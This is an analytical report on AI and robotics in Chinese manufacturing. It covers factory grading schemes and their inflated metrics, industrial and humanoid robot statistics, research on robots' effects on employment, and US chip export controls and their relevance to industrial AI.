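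Shanghai also pays companies to set an example in using AI. To qualify under the commission's *2026年上海市制造业智能化发展项目申报指南* (2026), a company needs at least five high-quality datasets, five AI models or agent systems, and five valuable applications that cut costs and can be copied by others. The last condition is the most useful, because a company can build a dataset or an agent that nobody uses. Shanghai's July 2026 measures also offer up to 20 million yuan ($3 million) for a platform that organises industrial data, including the know-how of veteran workers.

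Shanghai's most impressive figures measure sales of AI rather than its use in factories. China Daily, citing a white paper on AI in the city's manufacturing, reports that output at 394 Shanghai AI companies rose by 39.6% in the first nine months of 2025. The newspaper separately credits the city's efforts since 2022, which include certifying 42 "industrial internet pioneers", with connecting more than 360,000 businesses and reducing operating costs by 20%. But a business can be connected to a platform without using AI on its production line.

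### Showcase plants and relabelled machines

Factories enter the official grades partly because they already perform well, which makes the grades a poor test of AI. Even for the basic grade, Chongqing Municipality's *2026年重庆市基础级智能工厂（数字化车间）和先进级智能工厂条件* (2026) requires a project to have cut operating costs by at least 15%, raised production efficiency by 10% and improved energy efficiency by 8%. Any later survey of Chongqing's basic factories will find gains of at least this size, because factories without them didn't qualify.

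The foreign literature has a similar problem. The World Economic Forum chose 12 companies to illustrate China's industrial transformation. One of them, the scanner maker GE Hangwei Medical Systems, reports a tenfold increase in its capacity to produce core components, a 70% reduction in testing time and a 99.7% pass rate at the first attempt. Demand for these components was surging, so the company had a reason to expand anyway, and much of the tenfold increase probably came from new equipment.

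Older automation can also be counted as AI. Jiangsu's *江苏省制造业领域人工智能技术场景应用自评测参考* (2026), a guide for companies rating their own use of AI, covers 33 scenarios with up to three levels in each. The higher levels involve technology such as generative AI and groups of cooperating agents. But the entry level in some scenarios requires technology that many factories had before it was called AI. Product design requires software that can adjust parameters and run basic simulations, warehousing requires automated equipment, basic sensors and stock-control software, and energy management requires smart meters that collect data and flag unusual consumption.

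The province consults the ratings when it chooses factories for the advanced grade and above. A companion guide links companies' digitalisation scores to the grades, from 60 points for basic to 90 for leading. Chongqing's economic commission pays 10% of the cost of a "future factory", up to 5 million yuan ($750,000), which gives companies a reason to describe an ordinary upgrade as an AI project.

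CAICT is more candid about what the leading companies have achieved. In its 2026 report, it estimates that they use AI in 45% to 70% of scenarios, but mostly for isolated jobs such as inspecting products and predicting process readings. It finds that AI hasn't yet changed how these companies manufacture. It also warns that much industrial AI learns patterns from past data without modeling the underlying physics or chemistry, which makes the results unstable and hard to explain.

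### The effect on productivity

The International Labour Organization (ILO) reported in September 2026 that production efficiency at some Chinese manufacturers had risen by 20% to 30% after they adopted AI, according to Xinhua. The figure is for companies where AI worked well, and an average would also include those where it did little or failed.

*How and when will AI impact the economy*, an ILO brief on China, breaks jobs down into tasks, estimates how much AI could speed up each one, and combines the results into estimates for occupations and the whole economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the bank Goldman Sachs have used similar methods. This is a reasonable way to forecast AI's potential, but it can't show whether a factory in Hebei has become more productive, because that depends on whether the company uses the time it saves.

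Measuring AI's effect on factories requires comparing those that adopted it with similar ones that didn't. Suppose output per worker rises by 25% in the two years after a group of factories installs AI, and by 18% at similar factories that bought new machines but no AI. AI then accounts for about seven percentage points of the increase, and the 25% before-and-after figure is more than three times its effect. None of the factory results above includes such a comparison.

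In the closest precedent, Branstetter and Li made this kind of comparison for Made in China 2025 and found no clear gain in productivity. They studied a government programme, mostly before 2019, so the result is weak evidence about today's AI, but it shows how easily a simpler comparison could have misled.

A better study could use MIIT's grades, because factories receive them at different times. Researchers couldn't just compare graded factories with all the others, since officials select for good performance. If the ministry released the scores, researchers could compare graded factories with applicants that narrowly missed a grade.

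### Large and small companies

The official adoption rates and the grading scheme both exclude the smallest manufacturers, using the same revenue threshold. The rates therefore can't measure the gap between large and small companies, but the costs suggest it is wide. Ruilijie's data team of 80 would outnumber the entire workforce of many parts makers. CAICT finds that most manufacturers manage their data poorly and that most industrial data can't be used directly to train a model.

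There also seems to be a regional gap. Anhui province ranks fifth in China for the use of AI in key manufacturing scenarios, according to Ma and Wang. But its rate of 34.8% is barely above the national average of 34.2%, so most provinces must be below the average, and a few industrial ones raise it.

Even the lowest grade can be hard for a small company to reach. In Chongqing, a project must cost at least 5 million yuan to qualify, which is a quarter of a year's sales for a manufacturer at the revenue threshold. The city has halved the minimum in its poorer mountain and reservoir districts.

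## Industrial and humanoid robots

Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The IFR is a trade association that surveys robot suppliers each year. The United States came second, with almost 38,500. Annual installations in China had jumped nearly 60% in 2021, to 268,000, and then levelled off at a little under 300,000 a year, according to Wübbeke's *Industrial robot installations* (2026).

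China's operational stock, the number of industrial robots in use, passed 1 million in 2021 and reached 2,027,000 in 2024, according to the IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The 2024 figure was about 44% of the world's industrial robots.

Chinese suppliers sold 195,000 of the robots installed in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, but their share of the home market slipped from 57% to 55%. Foreign suppliers sold the other 159,000, and their sales grew faster, by 27% according to the IFR figure in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

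Car factories probably account for much of foreign suppliers' gain. They installed 78,900 robots in 2025, 21,700 more than the year before, and foreign companies had supplied 69% of the car industry's robots in 2024. If that share held in 2025, car factories bought about 15,000 of the roughly 32,000 additional foreign robots.

China's official figures for robot output are much higher than the IFR's figures for installations. MIIT counted 595,000 industrial robots made in China in the first nine months of 2025, according to TechNode's *China produces 76,300 industrial robots in September, up 28.3% y-o-y* (2025). Output includes exports and robots from foreign companies' Chinese plants, and MIIT may also count simpler machines. The IFR's figures better show how many robots Chinese factories install.

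### Why China's robot density fell by two-thirds

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 employees. Robohub's *China overtakes USA in robot density, according to World Robotics 2022 Report* cites an IFR figure of 322 for Chinese manufacturing in 2021, fifth in the world and ahead of the United States for the first time. By 2023 the figure was 470, which the World Economic Forum still used in 2026. But the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* lists China at only 166 for 2024, 22nd in the world, and the United States at 307, eighth.

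China's reported robot density fell because the IFR changed the number of workers it divides by, citing updated data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, by the blogger ameliakmichael, had already identified the problem by calculating the workforce that the earlier figure implied. With 1.76 million robots and a density of 470 per 10,000 workers, China would have had only 37 million manufacturing workers. That is close to an official count of employees in "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that omits private companies. China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people.

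| Count | Robots | Manufacturing workers | Robots per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR's old method, 2023 | 1.76 million | 37 million | 470 |
| ameliakmichael's estimate, 2023 | 1.76 million | 105 million | 167 |
| IFR's new method, 2024 | 2.03 million | About 122 million (implied) | 166 |
| All employees but no self-employed, 2024 | 2.03 million | 105 million | 193 |

The IFR's new figure closely matches the earlier estimate partly by coincidence, though the blogger treats it as confirmation. The two figures are for different years, and the IFR now seems to include the self-employed. The new figure implies a workforce of 122 million, close to the 123 million manufacturing workers that Reuters reported in *Can AI-Trained Humanoid Robots Solve China’s Labor Crisis* (Allwork.Space, 2025). On either method, China has a lower robot density than the United States, though its density rose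 by 17% in a year.

Density and installations measure different things. China is adding far more robots than any other country, but it has so many factory workers that the average one still works alongside fewer robots than an American does. Robots are also unevenly spread. About 20% of companies in Huizhou, an electronics centre in Guangdong, had adopted them by the late 2010s, while none had in Qianjiang, in Hubei, according to a survey cited by Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*

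### Policy, wages and the 2015 target

The IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. The national "Robot+" programme promotes the use of robots across the economy, and MERICS's *Embodied AI* reports that doubling the density of robots in manufacturing is among Beijing's aims. Whether China reaches that goal will depend partly on which workers officials count. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects. Guangdong alone promised $150 billion for robots and automation centres, according to Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*

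Chinese factories would have bought many robots without this help, because labour was getting more expensive. In *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied companies that imported robots between 2001 and 2012, when more than 80% of China's robots came from abroad. They found that minimum wage rises affected companies' decisions to adopt robots even before the 2015 plan.

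The plan's roadmap called for Chinese suppliers to hold 70% of the home market for robots by 2025. They reached 55%, up from 47% in 2023 but about 53,000 robots short of the target. Their share varies widely by industry. In 2024 Chinese companies supplied every robot installed in textiles, leather and clothing, 90% in metal and machinery, and 59% in electronics, but 31% in the car industry. MERICS finds that Chinese makers lead in cheap and mid-range robots, while foreign companies such as ABB and Fanuc still dominate the high end.

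Robot makers also depend on foreign parts. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK provide 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. A ball screw turns a motor's rotation into straight-line movement, and a worn or badly made one puts the gripper in the wrong place. Most leading Chinese developers of AI-controlled robots use computing products from the American company Nvidia, including its Jetson modules, which are small computers that run AI inside the robot. Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot, three of China's best-known humanoid makers, were among the first companies to receive the latest Jetson modules.

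China is stronger in motors, batteries, sensors and the rare-earth magnets used in motors, partly because its electric car industry uses many of the same parts. Most of China's industrial robots still need little AI. In *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy*, the IFR expects wide use of AI in conventional industrial robots to take another five to ten years.

### What robots did to workers' jobs and pay

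Giuntella, Lu and Wang followed 7,098 people through a national household survey that Peking University ran every two years from 2010 to 2016. In 2010, all were non-farm wage workers aged 16 to 59. They lacked data on which employers had bought robots, so the economists estimated how exposed each city was to robots. For each industry, they multiplied its share of the city's jobs in 2000 by the number of robots per thousand workers in that industry nationally, then added up the results. For example, if 40% of a city's jobs were in electronics, with ten robots per thousand workers, and 60% were in textiles, with one per thousand, the city's exposure would be 4 + 0.6 = 4.6.

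An industry in China might buy robots because its workers are already leaving. To avoid mistaking this for an effect of robots, the economists used robot adoption by the same industries in nine European countries to predict exposure in China. European carmakers, for example, buy more robots as the technology improves, regardless of what happens to jobs in Wuhan. The study also tracks changes in each person over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as schooling.

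The table gives the estimated effect of raising exposure by one standard deviation, a typical difference between cities and years.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | 5.4 percentage points lower |
| Chance of being unemployed | 4.3 percentage points higher |
| Chance of having left the labour force | 1.2 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Hourly pay of those in work | 7.8% lower |
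| Monthly hours of those in work | 8% higher |
| Annual pay of those in work | No significant change |

People who kept their jobs therefore earned about as much as before but worked longer hours. Job losses fell mainly on the less educated. The chance of having a job fell by 7.2 percentage points among people with no more than a middle-school education, but did not change significantly among those with at least three years of college. Workers aged 45 to 59 lost more jobs than younger ones, and some retired early. Younger workers were more likely to take technical training.

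An earlier version of the study, *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022), also found that families in more exposed cities didn't cut their spending but borrowed 10% more. They invested 24% more in their children's after-school activities, perhaps because parents saw which jobs robots were replacing.

The results are strong for the period but have some limits. The study compares cities with more and less exposure to robots, so it can't show how many jobs robots destroyed or created in China as a whole. The pay estimates are weaker than the job estimates because they come from a smaller group, rely on what people told interviewers, and stop in 2014. The robots were also mostly fixed-program machines. China installed 96,500 robots in 2016, little more than a quarter of the 2025 figure.

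Ma and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the same years. China's manufacturing exports grew 30% in 2010 but fell 7% in 2016, and the economists tested whether cities with more robots coped better. They used customs records of imported robots, which show where machines went more directly than national industry figures do. For an export shock of average size, having relatively many robots rather than relatively few (the 75th percentile of cities rather than the 25th) raised a city's employment by about 0.16 percentage points. Companies in cities with more robots made up for lost exports by selling more in China.

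The two studies can both be right. Ma and colleagues measured whether robots softened one particular shock, which robots could do even if they reduced employment overall. The findings on who gains are also consistent, since Ma and colleagues found that companies hired more managers with degrees. The rise in unemployment in the first study is hard to reconcile with the official argument that robots fill jobs for which China lacks workers, because in a city with a real labour shortage, people who lost their jobs to robots should have found other work fairly quickly. The shortage may be more serious now, but no comparable study covers recent years.

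### Humanoids and their training grounds

Humanoid robots have bodies roughly like a person's, though some roll on wheels instead of walking. In principle they could use tools, shelves and doors designed for people, so a factory wouldn't need to rebuild its production line for them. In its 2023 guidance, MIIT set goals of mass-producing humanoid robots by 2025 and having a secure supply chain for them by 2027.

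Building humanoid robots' bodies has proved easier than controlling them. To collect the data needed for control, governments have built training centres where people operate robots all day. eWeek reported in June 2026 that more than 100 robots from different companies train side by side at a centre in Shanghai. Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes a centre in Beijing with full-size copies of 16 settings, including factories, homes and care facilities. In June 2026 MIIT and the regulator of state-owned companies announced that ten provinces would each have to name at least 20 sites for training robots in real workplaces.

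Reuters reporters visited a centre in Liuzhou, in the southern region of Guangxi, where about a dozen trainers work with more than 100 humanoid robots (*Humanoid robots aren’t ready to take jobs yet*, Daily Observer, 2026). The regional government paid UBTech $18 million for the robots and other equipment. Trainers wear a headset to see through a robot's cameras and move the robot with handheld controllers that track their own movements. A novice may need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, and an experienced trainer may need 50. The centre hopes to sell the data from this training to factories, but three of its staff told Reuters that it had no clear way to make a profit.

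### How recorded movements train a robot

To teach a robot to lift a crate onto a shelf, for example, a trainer guides it through the task while a computer records camera images, joint positions and the trainer's movements at each moment. Someone then labels the recording with an instruction, such as "put the crate on the shelf".

Developers then use thousands of recordings to train a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and produces movements. During training, the model predicts what the trainer did next. If it predicts that the hand moved seven centimetres to the left and the trainer actually moved it four, the error is three centimetres. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make such errors smaller across all the recordings. In the simplest version, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of

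(a − f_θ(o, l))²

where o is what the robot senses, l is the instruction, a is the trainer's movement and f_θ(o, l) is the model's prediction. Once trained, the model can control the robot without a person.

This method works best when the job resembles the recordings. A small mistake can leave the hand in a position that no trainer recorded, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. Reuters reports that a robot may do a task correctly at one workstation but fail at another because the lighting, angle or surface is different. In a factory, whether a part fits often depends on the last centimetre or even millimetre of a movement.

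More varied data should help, but developers have only 500,000 hours of good training data and need 100 million, according to industry estimates cited by Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology. A thousand robots recording for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take about 50 years to fill that gap, even if every hour were usable. Using 50,000 robots would cut that to about one year, which helps explain why some investors defend building robots before customers want them. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, doubts the approach because of the "inherent slowness" of collecting data by hand, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

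Companies are trying faster ways to gather training data. Galbot, a Beijing company, trains robot hands on grasps simulated with Nvidia's software, and other developers use videos of people. X Square Robot has collected data in 100 homes. Sharing data between companies is difficult because a movement recorded on one robot may not suit another with longer arms or different joints. Draft national guidelines call for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, and the NDRC expects common standards to reduce the cost of adapting a model to a new robot body, as Yicai reported in August 2026.

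### How many humanoids China makes

China had more than 140 humanoid robot developers in 2025 and shipped 14,400 humanoids, or 84.7% of the world total, according to an industry report cited by Xinhua. Other counts for the same year differ. MERICS reports that China produced 12,800, and Bank of America estimates that worldwide shipments were about 20,000, of which Chinese companies made 95%.

Estimates for 2026 vary even more. The Committee of 100, a Chinese industry group, estimates that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). But AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 in the same period and cites the research firm Counterpoint for its 43.1% share of the world market (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). AgiBot's figures would imply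 a world total of only about 22,500.

| Who counted | Period | Chinese humanoids | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry report cited by Xinhua | 2025 | 14,400 shipped | About 17,000 |
| MERICS | 2025 | 12,800 made | About 14,000 |
| BofA | 2025 | About 19,000 shipped | About 20,000 |
| Committee of 100 | First half of 2026 | Over 40,000 shipped | About 41,000 |
| Counterpoint, cited by AgiBot | First half of 2026 | Not given | About 22,500 |

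Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, warns against comparing the committee's figure with the 2025 figure of 14,400, because neither report includes its counting method. One count might include small robots for homes and schools that the other leaves out. Even one company's total depends on what is counted. In 2025, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215.

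Capacity to make humanoids is growing faster than sales. At the end of 2025 UBTech could make more than 6,000 a year, but it sold 1,079 full-size ones that year. In May 2026 the parts supplier Lingyi iTech opened a plant in Beijing that aims to make 10,000 robots a year at first and 500,000 by 2030. The NDRC wants a national pilot base to help small companies move from prototypes to mass production. An MIIT official said in July that China expected to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026.

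### Who buys them

Few of the buyers are factories that need workers. In 2025, more than 70% of Unitree's revenue came from research uses and less than 10% from industry, and about half of that industrial revenue was for corporate tours. These figures come from an investigation by the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated and summarised in *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026). Ding is not a neutral source, as he has long argued that China is weak at spreading AI through its economy, but the sales figures are hard to dismiss.

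Many of the other buyers are governments or state-owned companies. Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 public tenders and found that Chinese governments at all levels spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier and $6 million in the first half of 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, UBTech won contracts worth at least $123 million to supply state-owned companies, more than its humanoid revenue for the whole year.

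Some state-owned companies invest in a robot maker, set up a data centre with it and then buy its robots for the centre, according to LatePost. The purchases raise the robot maker's revenue, which helps it attract more investors. One company's listing documents show that four of its five largest customers were local governments or bodies linked to the state. Visitors to some training centres found idle robots and no buyers for the data. One centre that had bought robots for 80 million yuan ($12 million) resold some to schools.

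State Grid, the national power utility, has real inspection and repair work to do, so its planned purchases would be a better test. In April 2026 it announced plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs. State media reported that each machine would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour costs. MERICS cites an annual labour cost of about 80,000 yuan ($12,000) for the kind of worker a humanoid might replace. At that rate, each machine would have to do the work of six to ten people. Grid workers may well cost more, and some of the work is dangerous, but the claim looks optimistic.

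### What they can do reliably in 2026

Humanoids do best at repetitive handling in settings that change little. Seven robots from the Shenzhen company Ai² Robotics served drinks to journalists for seven straight days during the APEC summit in November 2026, according to People's Daily's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026). Galbot's robots pick medicines from shelves for online orders at pharmacies in more than two dozen cities. Each item takes about a minute, and the company reports a success rate above 95%. A robot working nonstop might therefore fail up to three times an hour, usually because it couldn't grasp the item. A pharmacist can fix that, but three stoppages an hour would be a serious problem on a car assembly line.

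JAKA's robot in the headlight factory is the most promising factory case, but it too runs on wheels and does one kind of handling job. Other factories mostly run trials. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that someone has to change the hands or tools of UBTech's Walker S2 when it switches tasks. A staff member at the Liuzhou centre estimated that its robots do simple tasks at 20% of human speed, but thought they might catch up in two or three years. LatePost's reporters watched one robot take 70 seconds to move a bearing from a tray to a nearby bin.

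Carmakers already have better machines than humanoids for most jobs, so they need humanoids less than the publicity suggests. Xiaomi says it has automated 91% of assembly at its Beijing car plant, where more than 700 industrial robots weld, rivet and glue the bodies. The company is also training humanoids to fit nuts. Geely tested UBTech's humanoids at a factory in Ningbo, but told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles "handle all key tasks" on the working line. The IFR doesn't expect mass use of humanoids in factories in the near or medium term.

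Cost is a further obstacle. Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, estimates that a humanoid would be commercially viable at 160,000 yuan ($24,000), the cost of a worker for two years. Chinese humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, according to MERICS. The calculation assumes that the robot replaces one person. A robot that works at half human speed could match a person's output by working two shifts, but one at 20% of human speed would manage only 60% even over three shifts. Neither case includes repairs or the engineers who set the robot up.

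Prices are falling, so this may change. Leju Robotics' full-size Kuavo cost about $46,000 in 2025, 26% less than a year earlier. Unitree sells its G1 for around €11,650, well below Guotai's threshold. Most of Unitree's sales still go to researchers, which suggests that the robots' skills now limit factory use more than price does.

### Warnings of duplication and a bubble

The NDRC warned in November 2025 that companies were crowding into humanoids before the technology and business models had matured. In August 2026 its spokesperson, Li Chao, called on local governments to build on their own strengths and avoid "blind imitation", as Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026) reports. Li also announced more support for training grounds, data collection and trials, which gives local officials more reasons to join the rush the NDRC is trying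 to slow.

Local governments have so far followed investors into robotics. Shenzhen wants more than 1,200 embodied AI companies by 2027. Beijing's E-Town district offers robot companies sales subsidies, free workspace, computing support and vouchers for buying data. Suppliers from other industries are also entering the field. People's Daily's *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026) describes makers of heated towel rails, vacuum-cleaner motors and phones that now promote their robotics business to investors, although that business often brings in less than 1% of their sales.

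The results resemble those in other crowded Chinese industries. The daily rent for a dancing robot fell within a year from about $1,500 to between $440 and $600. Subsidies accounted for about 42% of 2025 profit at Deep Robotics, which mainly makes robot dogs. MERICS describes a price war among humanoid robot companies that are spending heavily before the industry is ready for commercial sales.

Investors have nevertheless paid very high prices for shares in Unitree, which rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in August 2026 and valued the company at around $50 billion before falling back. Unitree is profitable, and its revenue grew 56% to 1.8 billion yuan ($270 million) in the first nine months of 2026, but its peak valuation was about 140 times its annualized revenue. LatePost found that it spent 145 million yuan ($22 million) on research and development in 2025, which is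 little for a company whose customers are waiting for more capable robots.

Some analysts think the waste serves a purpose. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls it "part of the discovery mechanism", in which many companies fail and a few become competitive worldwide. She adds that overcapacity is hard to reverse. Electric cars followed this path, but they were already a proven product with a known use when China expanded production. Many founders and investors expect mergers and closures among humanoid makers to begin in late 2026 or 2027.

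China's parts suppliers would probably survive a shake-out. At RoboCup 2026, an international robot football competition in South Korea, almost all the humanoid teams used Chinese robots, according to a manager at the Korean robot maker AeiROBOT. The United States had banned imports of new Chinese humanoids that month.

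## Export controls on chips, models and AI technology

Chinese robot makers can still buy the small Nvidia computers that run AI inside their robots. The United States restricts exports to China of the far more powerful chips used in data centres, and China now proposes to restrict exports of its most capable AI models. How much these controls affect a factory depends first on how much computing it needs.

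### Computing for a frontier model and for a steel mill

Training a general-purpose model from scratch takes the most compute. Adapting a finished model to one industry takes far less, and running a small model beside a machine takes very little. Engineers estimate the cost of training with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of calculations, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

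Suppose a group of steelmakers further trains all 30 billion parameters of an open-weight model on 10 billion tokens of manuals, standards and production records. The training takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 billion, or 1.8 × 10²¹, calculations. Training a frontier model takes at least 10²⁶, about 56,000 times as many. The table assumes that Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip released in 2024, runs at 40% of its rated speed.

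| Job | Calculations | Time on 8 H200 chips | Time on 760 H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 10²⁶ | About 1,000 years | Over 10 years |
| Adapting an open-weight model to steel | 1.8 × 10²¹ | About a week | Under two hours |

A lab that wanted to finish the frontier model in 100 days would need about 29,000 H200s.

Inspection on the production line needs much less computing power. A camera system that checks 30 images a second, at 30 billion calculations an image, needs 0.9 trillion calculations a second. A small computer rated at 30 trillion could do this with 3% of its capacity.

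US rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The main control on AI chips starts at a TPP of 4,800. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, while the small inspection computer's is 240 when working with 8-bit numbers. The controls therefore have little effect on AI on the production line. They can make it harder or more expensive to adapt an industry model, but they affect frontier training most.

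### US chip controls up to November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and the trained parameters of some AI models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

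That decision left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have used this uncertainty to buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still applied to these subsidiaries wherever they were located, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

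The United States had meanwhile relaxed its policy on older chips. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has considered exports of H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested there by a third party, and check who will use them, including remotely.

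Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting access to restricted chips in data centres abroad. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 blocked much of this access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or several other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That equals about 760 H200s, the number in the last column of the table. A Chinese customer below the threshold could still adapt a steel model in an afternoon, but it would need more than ten years to train a frontier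 model.

The rule has several provisions to stop companies from splitting up or disguising large orders:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- The rule applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has bought the chips.
- Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the control.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the final customer has its headquarters in the United States.

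Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk future export restrictions. Manufacturers could be affected indirectly, because the threshold seems to apply to a data centre's Chinese customers as a group. For example, a carmaker that rents 20 chips could lose them because an AI lab rents thousands in the same data centre.

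The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters. The US government has still used its powers to restrict access to American models. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions.

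### The defence bill of December 2026

In early December Congress was preparing to add three export-control bills to its annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the bills' supporters needed.

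The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also cover remote access. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported chips are tracked by location or inventory. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

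The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier version would have banned servicing. This bill could do the most to limit China's domestic chip supply, because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and parts.

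Beijing had objected to all three measures in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China. It has stopped selling licensed H200s there, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter, Faisal reports.

### China's own chips

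Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The first figure comes from a government defending its controls and the second is a company target, so neither is a reliable count of Huawei's output.

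Chip counts also don't reflect a large difference in performance. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap listed the Ascend 950PR, its first new chip for 2026, at 1,000 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, which is a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H200. The most powerful chip on the roadmap, planned for late 2028, would have a TPP of 32,000, still below the roughly 36,000 of the Blackwell B200 that Nvidia introduced in 2024.

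In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire (2025) estimated that Huawei's total output of computing power would be about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production. Huawei partly compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity and makes the software harder to write.

This gap affects frontier labs much more than steel mills. On paper, adapting the steel model would take about two weeks on eight of Huawei's 2026 chips, compared with one week on eight H200s. Huawei also co-developed the model that forecasts furnace temperatures at Nanjing Steel, so a mill can buy chips, cloud computing and industrial software from the same company. China is therefore closer to the "AI + Manufacturing" plan's goal of a "secure and reliable supply" for adapting and running industrial models than for training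 frontier ones.

### Why factories use open-weight models

A manufacturer can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Its process records stay on site, which matters to companies that are reluctant to share data even with business partners. The model also keeps working if the internet connection fails, and a supplier can't withdraw or change it without warning.

Because the manufacturer has the model's parameters, its engineers can also retrain it on their own fault reports and then shrink it to run beside the production line. Downloading the parameters is free, but the company still has to pay for hardware and for people who can do this work. Suppliers of some closed models also allow retraining, but only through their own services and on their own terms.

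The largest open models aren't practical for most plants. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at four bits each, so a factory would need at least six Nvidia H200 chips just to hold them. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on one workstation graphics card.

Chinese labs' open models reach manufacturers through other companies. A lab releases a model, and a cloud provider or industrial software company adapts it for a sector and sells the result with installation and support. Factories that want more computing capacity may then rent it from the company that made the model, if that company has a cloud business, as Alibaba does. The lab itself may earn nothing from a factory that runs its model locally. It may also learn little from that factory, because the data the factory wants to protect stays on site.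 This weakens the argument that factory use steadily improves the underlying models.

US chip controls can delay the next open model, but factories keep any models they have already downloaded. So far, though, few Chinese manufacturers use large models of any kind.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation here means sending a rival's model a very large number of questions and training one's own model on the answers. This lets a company copy some of the model's abilities without access to its parameters, and with far less computing than the rival used to develop them.

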